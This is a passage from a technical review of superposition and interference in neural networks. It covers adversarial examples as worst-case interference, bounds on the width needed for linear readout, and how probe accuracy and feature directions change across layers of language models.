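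In the pentagon from the toy models, the only useful connections run from each feature to itself. The bias and the ReLU filter out the overlaps between different features, but these overlaps still appear in the network's weights.

In this example, we know which connections are useful. Olah and colleagues propose two ways to identify them in general. We can compare each weight with the one a network would learn if it had room for every feature, or remove the weight and see whether the loss rises. They applied the removal test to a copying network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they retrained the network from a different random start, the useful weights stayed clearly positive, while the interference weights changed independently.

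Weight size alone isn't enough to tell useful weights from useless ones. In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random pattern of useful connections, the two kinds overlapped in size. This overlap appeared only before training had fully converged, and Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary. But they had already seen similar overlap in a real one-layer language model, for a feature that detects base64, a way of writing data as text.

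In the earlier example with a million features in 4,000 dimensions, a connection has a typical strength of 0.016 if its reading and writing directions are unrelated. A useful connection of strength 0.05 would be about three times as strong, but a feature with a million possible inputs would have nearly 800 accidental positive connections stronger than that.

The 18-layer model has many such candidates. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked which of their connections joined features that were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the strongest one in a million positive connections, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of those features might be active together in a larger sample of text.

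Tracing a circuit over several layers makes the problem much worse. If one connection in 80 is useful, only one three-step path in 512,000 consists entirely of useful connections. Testing each connection by removing it would take far too long, since 10 million features form about 50 trillion pairs. Researchers can instead weight each connection by how often its two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that this removes many unrelated connections but gives high scores to some extremely weak ones. It also handles inhibition poorly, because a useful negative connection may prevent its two features from ever being active together.

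Interference weights make a model harder to analyse, but they need not disrupt its computation. On any one input, only connections from active features matter, and a threshold can remove their small unwanted effects. Interference weights therefore show which connections could carry errors, but not how much error they carry. Looking only at the features active on one prompt excludes most of these weights, and Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for developing the prompt-specific graphs.

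### Adversarial inputs as worst-case interference

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network fail. The average-case guarantees for overlapping features do not cover such inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that interference between features may be the main reason adversarial examples exist.

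Suppose an attacker can change every feature value in the example with a million features, and changes each one in proportion to its overlap with a target feature. The squared overlaps add up to about m/D = 250. If the changes have a combined length of 0.05, they raise the target's reading by

0.05 × √250 = 0.79.

Each feature changes by only about 0.00005, and random changes of the same combined length would move the reading by about 0.0008. Without overlap, an attack of this size could move it by at most 0.05. In a deep network, thresholds in earlier layers might remove such small changes, and an attacker who controls only the pixels of an image can't set every feature separately. But Gorton and Lewis argue that the attack can also repeat from layer to layer, because the false activations it creates at one layer become interfering inputs to the next.

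They tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer, which increases superposition, left the networks more vulnerable to changes of 10% of the input's length, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They then trained the networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs (*adversarial training*), which reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the features overlapped half as much on average in the robust one. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

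These toy networks compress their features only once, so the evidence on depth comes from ResNet18, an image classifier. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders at several depths and measured the average number of active features over 100,000 images. The one-step attack changes the image once, while the multi-step attack adjusts it repeatedly.

| Part of the network | Normal images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
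|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

They take the jump in the last stage as a sign that strong attacks exploit accumulated interference. But the multi-step attack is optimized to change the final answer, so we would expect a large effect near the output whatever the mechanism. The autoencoders may also need more features to describe unusual activations, which would again be an error of the tool. Under the one-step attack, the excess shrinks from 28% in the first layer to 2% in the last stage, so disturbances don't always grow with depth in this network.

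Gorton and Lewis also found that autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust ResNets more accurately with the same number of active features. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not reduce superposition everywhere, although it should if superposition causes the vulnerability to adversarial inputs. They used each autoencoder feature's share of the total activation to estimate how many features a layer uses. The estimate is 5 if five features have equal shares, and close to 1 if one feature dominates. They divided this estimate by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

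In small image classifiers, adversarial training increased the number of features by up to 100% when there were two classes to distinguish, but reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. Networks with 8 hidden neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks can add features for defence if they have spare capacity, but otherwise have to drop some.

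In their ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, and the later layers gained up to four times as many. In a version a quarter as wide, the later layers gained none.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The robust ResNets of Gorton and Lewis classify images into 1,000 categories, a hard task on which Bereska and colleagues would expect a loss of features. But a network that becomes more robust while storing more features is strong evidence against a simple rule that less superposition means more robustness. The feature count doesn't show which features overlap, so a network could add features and still become more robust by avoiding the most damaging overlaps. Neither study measures these overlaps in a real network, and Bereska and colleagues leave the causal link between superposition and robustness open.

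## What a linear probe can recover at different depths

An adversarial attack searches for the combination of features that interferes most with a target. That combination also determines how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read every feature correctly on every input. Garg and colleagues calculate this width and compare it with the width a nonlinear decoder needs.

### The width that linear readout needs

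Suppose a layer stores m features, at most k are active at once, and each feature has its own linear probe. Every reading has to be within ε of the feature's true value, whichever features are active. A width of order

k² log m

is enough for this, and Garg and colleagues prove that the width can't be much smaller than (k²/log k) log(m/k). Sparse optimization, a nonlinear method, needs only about k log(m/k).

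The k² appears because all k active features can shift a reading in the same direction, so each overlap has to stay below ε/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√D, so making them k times smaller requires a layer k² times as wide. The logarithm appears because even the largest of the roughly m²/2 overlaps has to stay below ε/k.

In the running example, k = 50 features are active out of m = 1,000,000, and the allowed error is ε = 1/2. Random directions then need a width of about 4k² ln(m)/ε², or 550,000. Sparse optimization needs a width of about k ln(m/k), or 500, times a constant factor.

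Sparse optimization does better than a linear probe because it looks for a small set of active features that reproduces the whole activation vector. If "dog" and "happy" account for the vector completely, adding "cat" doesn't improve the fit, even if the reading along the cat direction is 0.3. A linear probe has the same weights on every input, so it can't subtract the contribution of whichever features are active on a given input.

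Choosing better probes doesn't remove the k². The responses of every probe to every feature direction form an m × m table, which should have 1s on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. The probes and directions have only D dimensions, so the table has rank at most D, but a table this close to the identity needs a high rank. If D is too small, every large group of features therefore contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. Garg and colleagues count these pairs to show that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates these k features shifts the probe's reading by more than ε. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't help much either, because they never reverse the order of two readings.

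These are worst-case results, and typical inputs are much easier. Li and colleagues showed that a well-placed threshold needs a width of only about 3,200 if the active features are chosen at random. At a width of 4,000, a threshold works on typical inputs with about 60 active features, while the construction with random directions guarantees correct readings on every input for only four. The lower bound also covers all m features together, so it implies only that some probe fails on some input.

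The bounds are the same for every layer of a given width. Depth still matters if later layers have more active features or receive errors from earlier ones.

### How much carried-over noise a probe can tolerate

Suppose the errors from earlier layers add noise of variance s² to a reading, independent of the overlap noise in the current layer. A probe that reads along the feature's own direction then has a total noise variance of

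k/D + s².

By the earlier width formula for a well-placed threshold, reading all the features reliably then requires

k/D + s² < 1/(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.0154, and overlap takes up 0.0125 of it. This leaves 0.0029 for carried-over noise, which is less than a quarter of the interference that one layer produces.

The table shows results beyond this limit. The third column counts mistakes across all one million features with a threshold of 0.65. The last column is for a single probe with a threshold of 0.5, tested on inputs half of which contain the feature.

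| Carried-over noise s² | Total standard deviation | Wrong readings per input, all features | Accuracy of a single probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 | over 99.99% |
| a quarter of k/D | 0.13 | 0.2 | over 99.99% |
| equal to k/D | 0.16 | 20 | 99.9% |
| 4 times k/D | 0.25 | 4,700 | 97.7% |
| 10 times k/D | 0.37 | 40,000 | 91% |

If the carried-over noise is as large as one layer's own interference, the full readout makes twenty mistakes per input instead of one in every twenty inputs. A single probe would still be right 99.9% of the time, and its accuracy would fall to 91% only after ten layers' worth of unfiltered interference. So near-perfect probe scores at every layer can't rule out a large build-up of noise.

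A trained probe can do better than the formula if the noise is concentrated in a few directions, but no probe can avoid noise that is equally strong in every direction. Suppose the carried-over noise has a variance of 4 along a single direction n, which has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the feature direction w. This noise adds 0.1² × 4 = 0.04 to the variance of a reading along w, over three times the overlap noise. The probe w − 0.1n is at right angles to n, so it picks up none of the noise and keeps 99% of the signal. In general, if the noise has covariance matrix N, the best probe direction is N⁻¹w, which gives little weight to noisy directions. A probe that avoids 400 noisy directions out of 4,000 would typically lose 10% of the signal.

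In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) computed a direction for each of several mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces, from average activations on texts about them. Each direction was evaluated by its AUC, the probability that a text about the concept scores higher than a text about something else, so chance is 0.5. Directions computed by comparing each concept with non-mathematical text all pointed largely the same way, and their average AUC in a 7-billion-parameter model was 0.60. Subtracting the average over all concepts removed the shared component and raised the AUC to 0.75.

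In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), trained linear classifiers separated true statements from false ones more accurately than the difference between the two groups' average activations did. The direction a classifier learns can still be close to the difference in averages. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares the two for reasoning versus memorization and finds an average cosine similarity of 0.85 over 28 layers, with the lowest values in the middle of the network.

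Two probes can also point in very different directions and still make nearly the same predictions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truth probes from different domains are much more similar after a rescaling that makes the data vary equally in every direction. Without that rescaling, differences along many unimportant directions dominate the comparison. A low cosine similarity between two layers' probes is therefore weak evidence that the feature's direction changed between those layers.

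### How accuracy changes with depth

If interference simply built up, probe accuracy would fall steadily after the layer that computes a property. Real curves have several different shapes.

Token identity is the simplest property to follow, since the input determines it completely. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer to recover the current token from its activation vector, in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for text similarity. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. Accuracy would not have recovered if noise had only built up. Either the middle layers still held the token's identity in a form that a linear probe couldn't read, or attention copied it back from other tokens.

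Scores for classifying whole sentences showed a similar dip in the middle layers. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the last one.

Probes recover other properties best from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues review studies in which probes for sentiment and toxicity peak in the middle layers and then decline, and another in which information about time and place levels off about halfway through. In all six models measured in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), probe accuracy peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the model, then fell by 7 to 12 percentage points. The published peaks ranged from 74% to 85%.

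For some properties, probe accuracy does not decline in the late layers. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, probed for the kind of task in a short prompt, such as arithmetic or sentiment analysis. Accuracy rose up to the last layers in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium. They describe the smaller DistilGPT2 as peaking earlier, around layers 5 and 6, but those are its last layers because it has only six. The evidence is fairly weak because they report accuracy at the end of GPT-2 Medium as nearly 90% in one test and 73% in another.

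The last layer can hold quite detailed information. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations and five verbs. Linear probes on the last-layer activation of the full stop recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy in three language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, single directions separated the two classes perfectly through to the last of 28 layers. These results show that deep layers are not generally unreadable, but perfect scores on an easy task could hide a lot of added noise, as in the table.

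### Explanations for late declines

A late decline in probe accuracy could come from accumulated interference. For the single probe in the table, a fall from 85% to 75% would take a 2.4-fold rise in total noise variance, which is plausible over half a network. But accuracy could also fall because later layers overwrite the property or convert the activations into a prediction of the next token, because the activations change in scale, or because the probe overfits.

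Where the decline occurs helps to distinguish these explanations. Gangloff measured concept separation at every layer of four models. Separation rose over the first quarter of the network, varied by at most 0.05 from there to the second-to-last layer, and dropped at the last. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.75 at layer 20, 0.77 at layer 24 and 0.71 at layer 27. If each layer added a similar amount of noise, separation would decline gradually, so something specific to the last layer is a better explanation. Preparing the output is an obvious candidate.

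Comparisons of base and chat models also suggest that interference isn't the only reason probes lose accuracy in later layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that, for truth probes, this loss is larger in base models, which only predict text, than in chat models. The base and chat versions have the same width and depth, so the difference must come from training. Training certainly changes what the last layers have to output, and it could also change the amount of interference.

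Scale is easier to rule out. If every activation vector becomes three times as long, a retrained probe can divide its weights by three and make the same predictions. Only a probe with a fixed threshold would fail. If the vectors grow by different factors on different inputs, normalization should largely undo the effect.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tests the effect of normalizing activations in language models that generate text by gradually filling in a whole passage. The probes predicted whether the model's answer was correct. In one model, LLaDA-flash, the AUC fell from a peak of 0.80 to 0.68 at the last layer. Normalizing the activations raised it only to 0.70, so activation scale explains little of the decline.

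The study also examined whether conversion towards output tokens hides the correctness signal from linear probes. In DiffuCoder, another of the models, the AUC barely declined, from a peak of 0.842 to 0.838 at the last layer, and a nonlinear decoder didn't beat the best linear probe. These results are evidence against the idea for DiffuCoder, but they don't settle what happens in LLaDA-flash.

Overwriting plausibly explains why probes recover token identity less well in the final layers, since a model that predicts the next token no longer needs the current one. But networks don't always remove information after using it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks, and trained probes to predict how strongly it preferred each task. They also replaced the activation at the end of the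 user's message with one from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. Replacing it at any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed the choice more than half the time, but replacing it at layer 35 had almost no effect. Later layers therefore no longer relied on that activation for the choice, yet the probes could still predict the preference from it at layer 59, and their accuracy declined only slowly.

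This gradual decline is closer to what we would expect from interference, where the residual stream carries the old feature forward while later layers add other material on top of it. But the same curve would appear if later layers partly erased the feature. Accuracy depends on the ratio of the gap between the two classes to the spread within each class, so the curve alone doesn't show whether the gap shrank or the spread grew. Researchers would have to track the two separately to find out.

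Sampling error and overfitting can also create apparent peaks. When Gangloff recalculated the results on 30 random halves of the texts, the best layer of a 64-layer model was layer 24 in ten cases and layer 60 in the other twenty. More flexible probes aren't necessarily more accurate. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, small neural networks were less accurate than linear classifiers, possibly because they overfitted. The information may therefore be present even if a nonlinear probe fails to recover it.

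### Retrained probes and fixed probes

Most of these curves come from probes retrained at every layer. A retrained probe can still detect a feature after its direction changes, or detect a recomputed version of it. Using the same probe at every layer is a stricter test, because the probe succeeds only if the signal remains readable along the original direction. If the fixed probe fails where a retrained one succeeds, the direction has changed but the property is still linearly readable. If both fail, interference is one possible cause.

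The direction that represents a concept changes considerably across layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 language models. For each concept, Henry divided the layers into stretches around the peaks in class separation and compared the directions at the start and end of each stretch. Their average cosine similarity over 493 combinations of concept and model was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have given about 0.97. Directions were more stable at the end of a stretch, with an average similarity of 0.83 to the next layer when there was one. Henry didn't measure whether they stayed the same up to the output.

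A change in a feature's direction can easily be mistaken for noise. Suppose a feature rotates until its cosine similarity with a fixed probe is 0.285, while its strength and the overlap noise stay the same. The probe's average reading for an active feature falls from 1 to 0.285, and a threshold of 0.5 then detects only about 3% of active cases. Moving the threshold to the new midpoint gives 90% accuracy, slightly below the table's figure for ten layers of carried-over noise. A probe retrained at the new layer would be as accurate as the original.

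Much of the change in direction between layers is common to many features, unlike noise. Gangloff found that concept directions in adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, and that directions computed from random groups of texts changed just as quickly. The similarities between concepts hardly changed from layer to layer. A single linear map, fitted on three quarters of the concepts, predicted how the others would change. Across four layers, its predictions had a similarity of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual directions, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when the directions were assumed not to change. Because the directions at every layer were computed from the same texts, shared sampling errors may make the map look somewhat more accurate than it is.

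*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) finds that directions related to risk-taking rotate with depth but keep their relations to one another. The similarity between one pair of directions stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

In the most direct test of fixed probes, Gilg and colleagues trained preference probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B and applied each one, unchanged, to the activations at the other layers. Probes from early layers did poorly on late ones, and vice versa. But from about layer 26 onward, a probe trained at one layer predicted preferences at any other layer in that range almost as well as a probe trained there. A single direction could therefore be used to predict preferences across more than 30 layers.

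The late probes transferred well even though their directions had cosine similarities as low as 0.5. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a reason this can happen, in a study of probes moved between models at the same layer. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's direction, so large changes at right angles to it make no difference.

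The Gemma result is good evidence that interference did not overwhelm this feature in the second half of the network. It can't show whether the network preserved the original signal or repeatedly wrote it again along the same direction. The accuracy measure was a correlation, which ignores overall changes in scale, so a probe with a fixed threshold might still have failed. The result also covers only one property in one model, and that property was chosen because it was likely to matter for the model's behaviour.

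A retrained probe can perform well even when a more general signal has been lost. At layer 32, Gilg and colleagues removed the preference probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe predicted preferences almost as well as the original on tasks like those in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on topics it had not seen. If interference obscured the original direction, a retrained probe could likewise rely on topic-specific cues and lose little accuracy on familiar tasks.

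A probe's high accuracy in an early layer can be misleading. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on them from layer 4. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 rated almost all the true ones as false and the false ones as true, while probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well. Accuracy on simple statements barely changes from layer 4 through the middle layers, even though the early and middle probes are reading different things.

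## What probe results establish about linear representation

The claim that a layer linearly represents a property can mean any of three things. The property may be *readable*, meaning that a linear probe predicts it well, which is all that probe accuracy measures. Its direction may be *dominant*, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation in the activations. Or the network may *use* the direction, meaning that later layers read it and changing it changes the output.

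### Interference and the three claims

When many features are in superposition, a probe can read one accurately even if no feature accounts for much of the variance. In the running example, 50 of a million features are active in 4,000 dimensions. Suppose half of the test inputs contain the probed feature, with value 1. Its variance is then 0.25, while the other features together have a variance of about 50. The probed feature accounts for only 0.5% of the total variance, yet a probe reads it with over 99.99% accuracy. If earlier layers add ten times as much noise as one layer's own interference, the feature's share falls to 0.05% and the probe's accuracy to 91%.

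A later layer that uses the feature acts on the noisy reading, so interference can trigger a response when the feature is absent. Interference also complicates experiments that test whether the model uses a feature. Researchers often *steer* a model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation vector. Adding eight times the feature's normal strength raises the vector's squared length from 50 to 114. The number of absent features that pass a threshold of 0.5 then rises from four to about 1,500, and any of them could be responsible for a change in the output. Normalization would bring the noise back down, but it would also shrink the fifty features that were already active to about two thirds of their size.

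Steering along a probe's direction can be much worse than steering along the feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which feature i has the direction cᵢ + λp and its probe has the direction cᵢ + λq, where p, q and all the cᵢ are nearly orthogonal unit vectors. With λ = 3, each probe reads its own feature as about 1 and the others as nearly 0, even though its cosine similarity with its feature is only 0.1. Adding a feature's direction to an activation raises only that feature's reading, but adding its probe's direction raises that reading by about 10 and every other feature's by about 9. This can't happen if the feature and probe vectors all have length close to 1, because a probe that reads its own feature as about 1 must then point in almost the same direction as the feature.

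### Properties that are readable in random networks

A wide layer can pass a probe test without having learned anything. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain this with a classical result about random neurons. Many smooth properties of the input can be written as a weighted average over all the neurons a random process could produce. A layer of D random neurons is a sample from that population, so a probe can use the same weights and average over the sample. As with any sample average, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/D.

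Their simulation turned a pair of numbers between −1 and 1 into 256 random cosine waves and passed these through a two-layer ReLU network with random weights. At a width of about 100, a linear probe already recovered nearly all of the variance in both numbers.

Hänni and colleagues prove a similar result for combinations of features. If few features are active, a single random ReLU layer makes the AND of every pair readable, and the width it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. The probe groups the neurons by the signs of their weights on the two features and compares the groups' outputs, as in Newgas's trained circuit. With 1,000 neurons and standard normal weights, chance differences between the groups cause an error of about 0.08 when only one feature is active, and other active features add more noise.

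Once two features a and b and their AND are readable, so is their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two holds:

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain a puzzling observation from *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), that probes on language models can read XORs of unrelated properties for which the model has no obvious use. In the comments, one reader proposed interference as the cause. If a network writes feature a slightly differently when b is also present, the activation vector is

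h = a·w_a + b·w_b + (a AND b)·δ,

where δ is the difference, and a probe along δ can read the AND. Interference can therefore make a property readable even if the network never needed to compute it.

The evidence for readable XORs is mixed. Another reader tried to reproduce the result on a different model and got over 90% accuracy on properties a and b separately, but at most 75% on their XOR. If a and b are independent and each holds half the time, a probe for "a or b" gets 75% on the XOR.

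### Reverse prediction, spectral concentration and transfer

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measurements to test for more than readability, given a known set of factors such as the positions of objects in an image.

- *Reverse predictivity* is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear map can predict from the factors. If a layer held two factors and 998 unrelated coordinates of equal variance, a probe would read both factors perfectly, but the reverse score would be only 0.002.
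- *Spectral concentration* shows whether the factors lie along the directions in which activations vary most. For two factors, it is the average share of each of the top two principal components that a linear map can predict from the factors.
- *Transfer* is the performance of a probe trained under one set of conditions and tested under another.

They call a layer a *linear world model* if the factors account for nearly all of its variance. Such a layer scores close to 1 on all three. The table gives the simulation results at a width of 1,024. For the transfer test, the probe was trained on inputs near the centre of the square and tested on inputs further out.

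| Network | Ordinary probe | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reverse predictivity distinguishes these networks best. The ordinary probe doesn't distinguish them, but penalizing large readout weights helps, because reading a factor from a low-variance direction requires such weights.

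A low reverse score is harder to interpret, because the score cannot exceed the share of variance in the top k principal components, where k is the number of independent factors. In the random network, the top two components hold only 25% of the variance, so a score of 0.2 is about 80% of the maximum. In the example with a million features, the probed feature has a reverse score of 0.005, which is 95% of its maximum. The tests would therefore reject that layer as a linear world model of the feature, although the layer is exactly linear by construction. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration underweight superposed features, and suggest transfer tests and sparse autoencoders for such features.

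They also tested six vision transformers on computer-drawn scenes of four people and two animals, in an underwater style and a western style. For DINOv3-B/16, a model trained without labels, linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the objects' positions. In an untrained copy, they explained 33%, or 66% with a better-tuned probe. The relative gap was much wider in reverse predictivity, which was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. On the underwater scenes, the two models reached 35% and 5% of the maximum.

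When Kutluozen and colleagues moved probes from one style to the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. They consider this their strongest evidence of learned structure, because the gap between the models remained after the change of style. But even after they rescaled the predictions to fit the new style, the trained model's probes explained only 16% of the variance when transferred one way and 31% when transferred the other. The directions the probes found are therefore only partly shared between styles.

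Readability and dominance can also move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest of the three DINOv3 models, the ordinary probe score rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169. We would expect this if larger models store more features, so that any one set of factors takes up a smaller share of the representation. If reverse predictivity fell from layer to layer, the cause could be either accumulated noise or more features. These tests have not yet been applied to language models.

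### Forms of the linear representation hypothesis

Lee and colleagues distinguish different forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form says that all features are directions, so a single counterexample refutes it, and researchers have found several. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Some recurrent networks store a token's position in the size of a vector, and some language models place numbers along a spiral when adding them.

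Probes can easily miss such shapes. Suppose the seven days sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. Along Wednesday's direction, Wednesday has a value of 1, Tuesday and Thursday have 0.62, and the other days have less. A threshold of 0.81 therefore identifies Wednesday perfectly, and the same threshold works for each of the other days along its own direction. All seven probes succeed, even though the days share two dimensions and their order around the circle matters. The gap between a day and its neighbours is only 0.38, compared with 1 for features at right angles, so much less interference is enough to cause errors.

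The weak form says that some features are directions. It is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues also describe a causal form from Park and colleagues (2024), which uses pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It requires that the differences between paired words lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

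Park and colleagues show that these requirements fit together at the last layer. There, the model scores each possible next token y by the dot product h·u_y, where u_y is the token's output direction, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This gives

ln[P(queen)/P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king).

The difference between two words' output directions is an exact linear probe for the difference between their logits. Noise from earlier layers can give the wrong word the higher logit, but it can't make the probe inaccurate, because the probe measures the output itself.

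The equation doesn't apply to earlier layers, whose activations go through further nonlinear steps before they reach the output. Lee and colleagues point out that the field's main theorems have the same restriction, including Jiang and colleagues' (2024) theorem that training to predict the next token encourages linear structure. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in middle layers, and the known nonlinear examples come mostly from the last layer. Why this happens is an open question, but one reason may be that the theorems concern a choice between output words, while many probing studies test properties, such as truth or sentiment, that don't correspond to a single choice of this kind.

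Results also depend on how researchers define the feature. Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A piece's colour is the XOR of whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black, and no linear probe can compute an XOR from those two facts alone. A researcher who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the model stored the board badly, or that noise had obscured it.

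The choice of data can matter as much. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim of linear representation should name the model, layer, feature, dataset and acceptable error. A claim that the model uses the representation should also specify an intervention and the change in output it should produce. In a layer with interference, the dataset determines how many features are active and which occur together, so a claim tested on short factual sentences could fail on long, complicated texts at the same layer.

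### Features that are present but hard to probe

A probe can fail even if every feature has its own direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when familiar features occur in new combinations. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions 120° apart, and two are active at a time. A probe for feature 1 is trained on inputs with features 1 and 2 and inputs with features 2 and 3. The direction w₁ − w₃ separates these two groups best, with readings of 1.5 and −1.5. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the reading is 0, exactly on the boundary. A probe along w₁ would have classified all three combinations correctly, but nothing in the training data favored it.

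With more features and continuous values, a single linear boundary may not be enough. In artificial data with up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83% accurate on new combinations. Sparse optimization, the nonlinear method from the last section, reached 92% when it had to learn the feature directions from data. Given the true directions, it reached about 97% even with 10,000 features. The activations therefore still contained information that the linear probes missed.

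This advantage nearly disappeared in a real language model. On eight text classification tasks at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse optimization with learned directions, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. These tasks used similar texts for training and testing, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of natural text that keeps some combinations of concepts out of the training data. The result supports linear probes for familiar kinds of input, but it doesn't show how accurate they would be on new combinations.

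A linear probe's failure in a deep layer is weak evidence that noise has destroyed the feature. The feature might be curved, as with the days of the week, or the label might be a poor match for what the model stores, as in Othello. If sparse optimization or another nonlinear decoder recovers the property, it was not lost, but the property may also survive when that decoder fails, because the decoder may have had too little data or the wrong directions.

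### Linear readout and nonlinear transport

Even if every layer is linearly readable, the steps between layers need not be linear. Adler and Shavit's cleaning step, for example, turns a reading of 0.2 into 0 and one of 0.8 into 1. A linear probe can read the feature before and after this step, but no linear map can replace the step, because a linear map that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 also keeps 0.2 at 0.2. Features also remain linearly readable throughout the deep networks that Hänni and colleagues designed, although half the layers exist only to apply a nonlinear correction.

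The nonlinearity is necessary because a linear step treats a reading of 0.3 the same way whether it comes from noise or a weakly active feature. It can discard noise only along directions that no feature uses, and a layer with many more features than dimensions has few of those. If such a network adds interference at every layer and all its features are still readable near the end, a nonlinear step must have removed some of the interference. Testing this requires reading all the features at once.

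Derivatives can also mislead. The cleaning step is flat around 0 and 1, so an analysis based on derivatives would find that the earlier feature has no effect on the later one, even though switching the earlier feature from 0 to 1 switches the output completely. A linear map fitted to clean data would match the step perfectly at 0 and 1 but miss how it corrects noise. Gangloff's linear maps between layers don't settle the matter either, because they predict average concept directions, and averaging removes most of the noise.

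The next layer may also need a more accurate reading than a probe does. If two readings a and b are always within ε of 0 or 1, a single neuron computing ReLU(a + b − 1) gives their AND with an error of at most 2ε. Repeating this without correction can double the error at every layer. If the readings have no gap between "absent" and "present", the next layer can't produce clean values, because finite weights can amplify a tiny difference only by a limited factor.

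Three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of two numbers, which is positive exactly when both numbers are. This contradicts the claim by Hänni and colleagues that, without a gap, no ReLU layer can make the AND linearly separable. Their distinction between features that are separable and features that can be read accurately still matters in deep layers, because noise can close most of the gap before it noticeably lowers a probe's accuracy. Researchers should therefore report the gap as well as the accuracy.

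### Relying on linear methods in deep layers

The best argument for linear methods is that networks begin every step with linear readings. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the normalized activations, and attention computes its queries, keys and values the same way. If only an elaborate decoder can recover a property, the next layer may not be able to use it either. This holds at any depth, though a layer with thousands of neurons can decode more than a single probe can. The results from Gemma-2-2B suggest that nonlinear decoding adds little on ordinary text. Gilg and colleagues' preference probes, which worked unchanged across more than 30 layers of a larger Gemma model, show that a direction can remain informative deep in a network.

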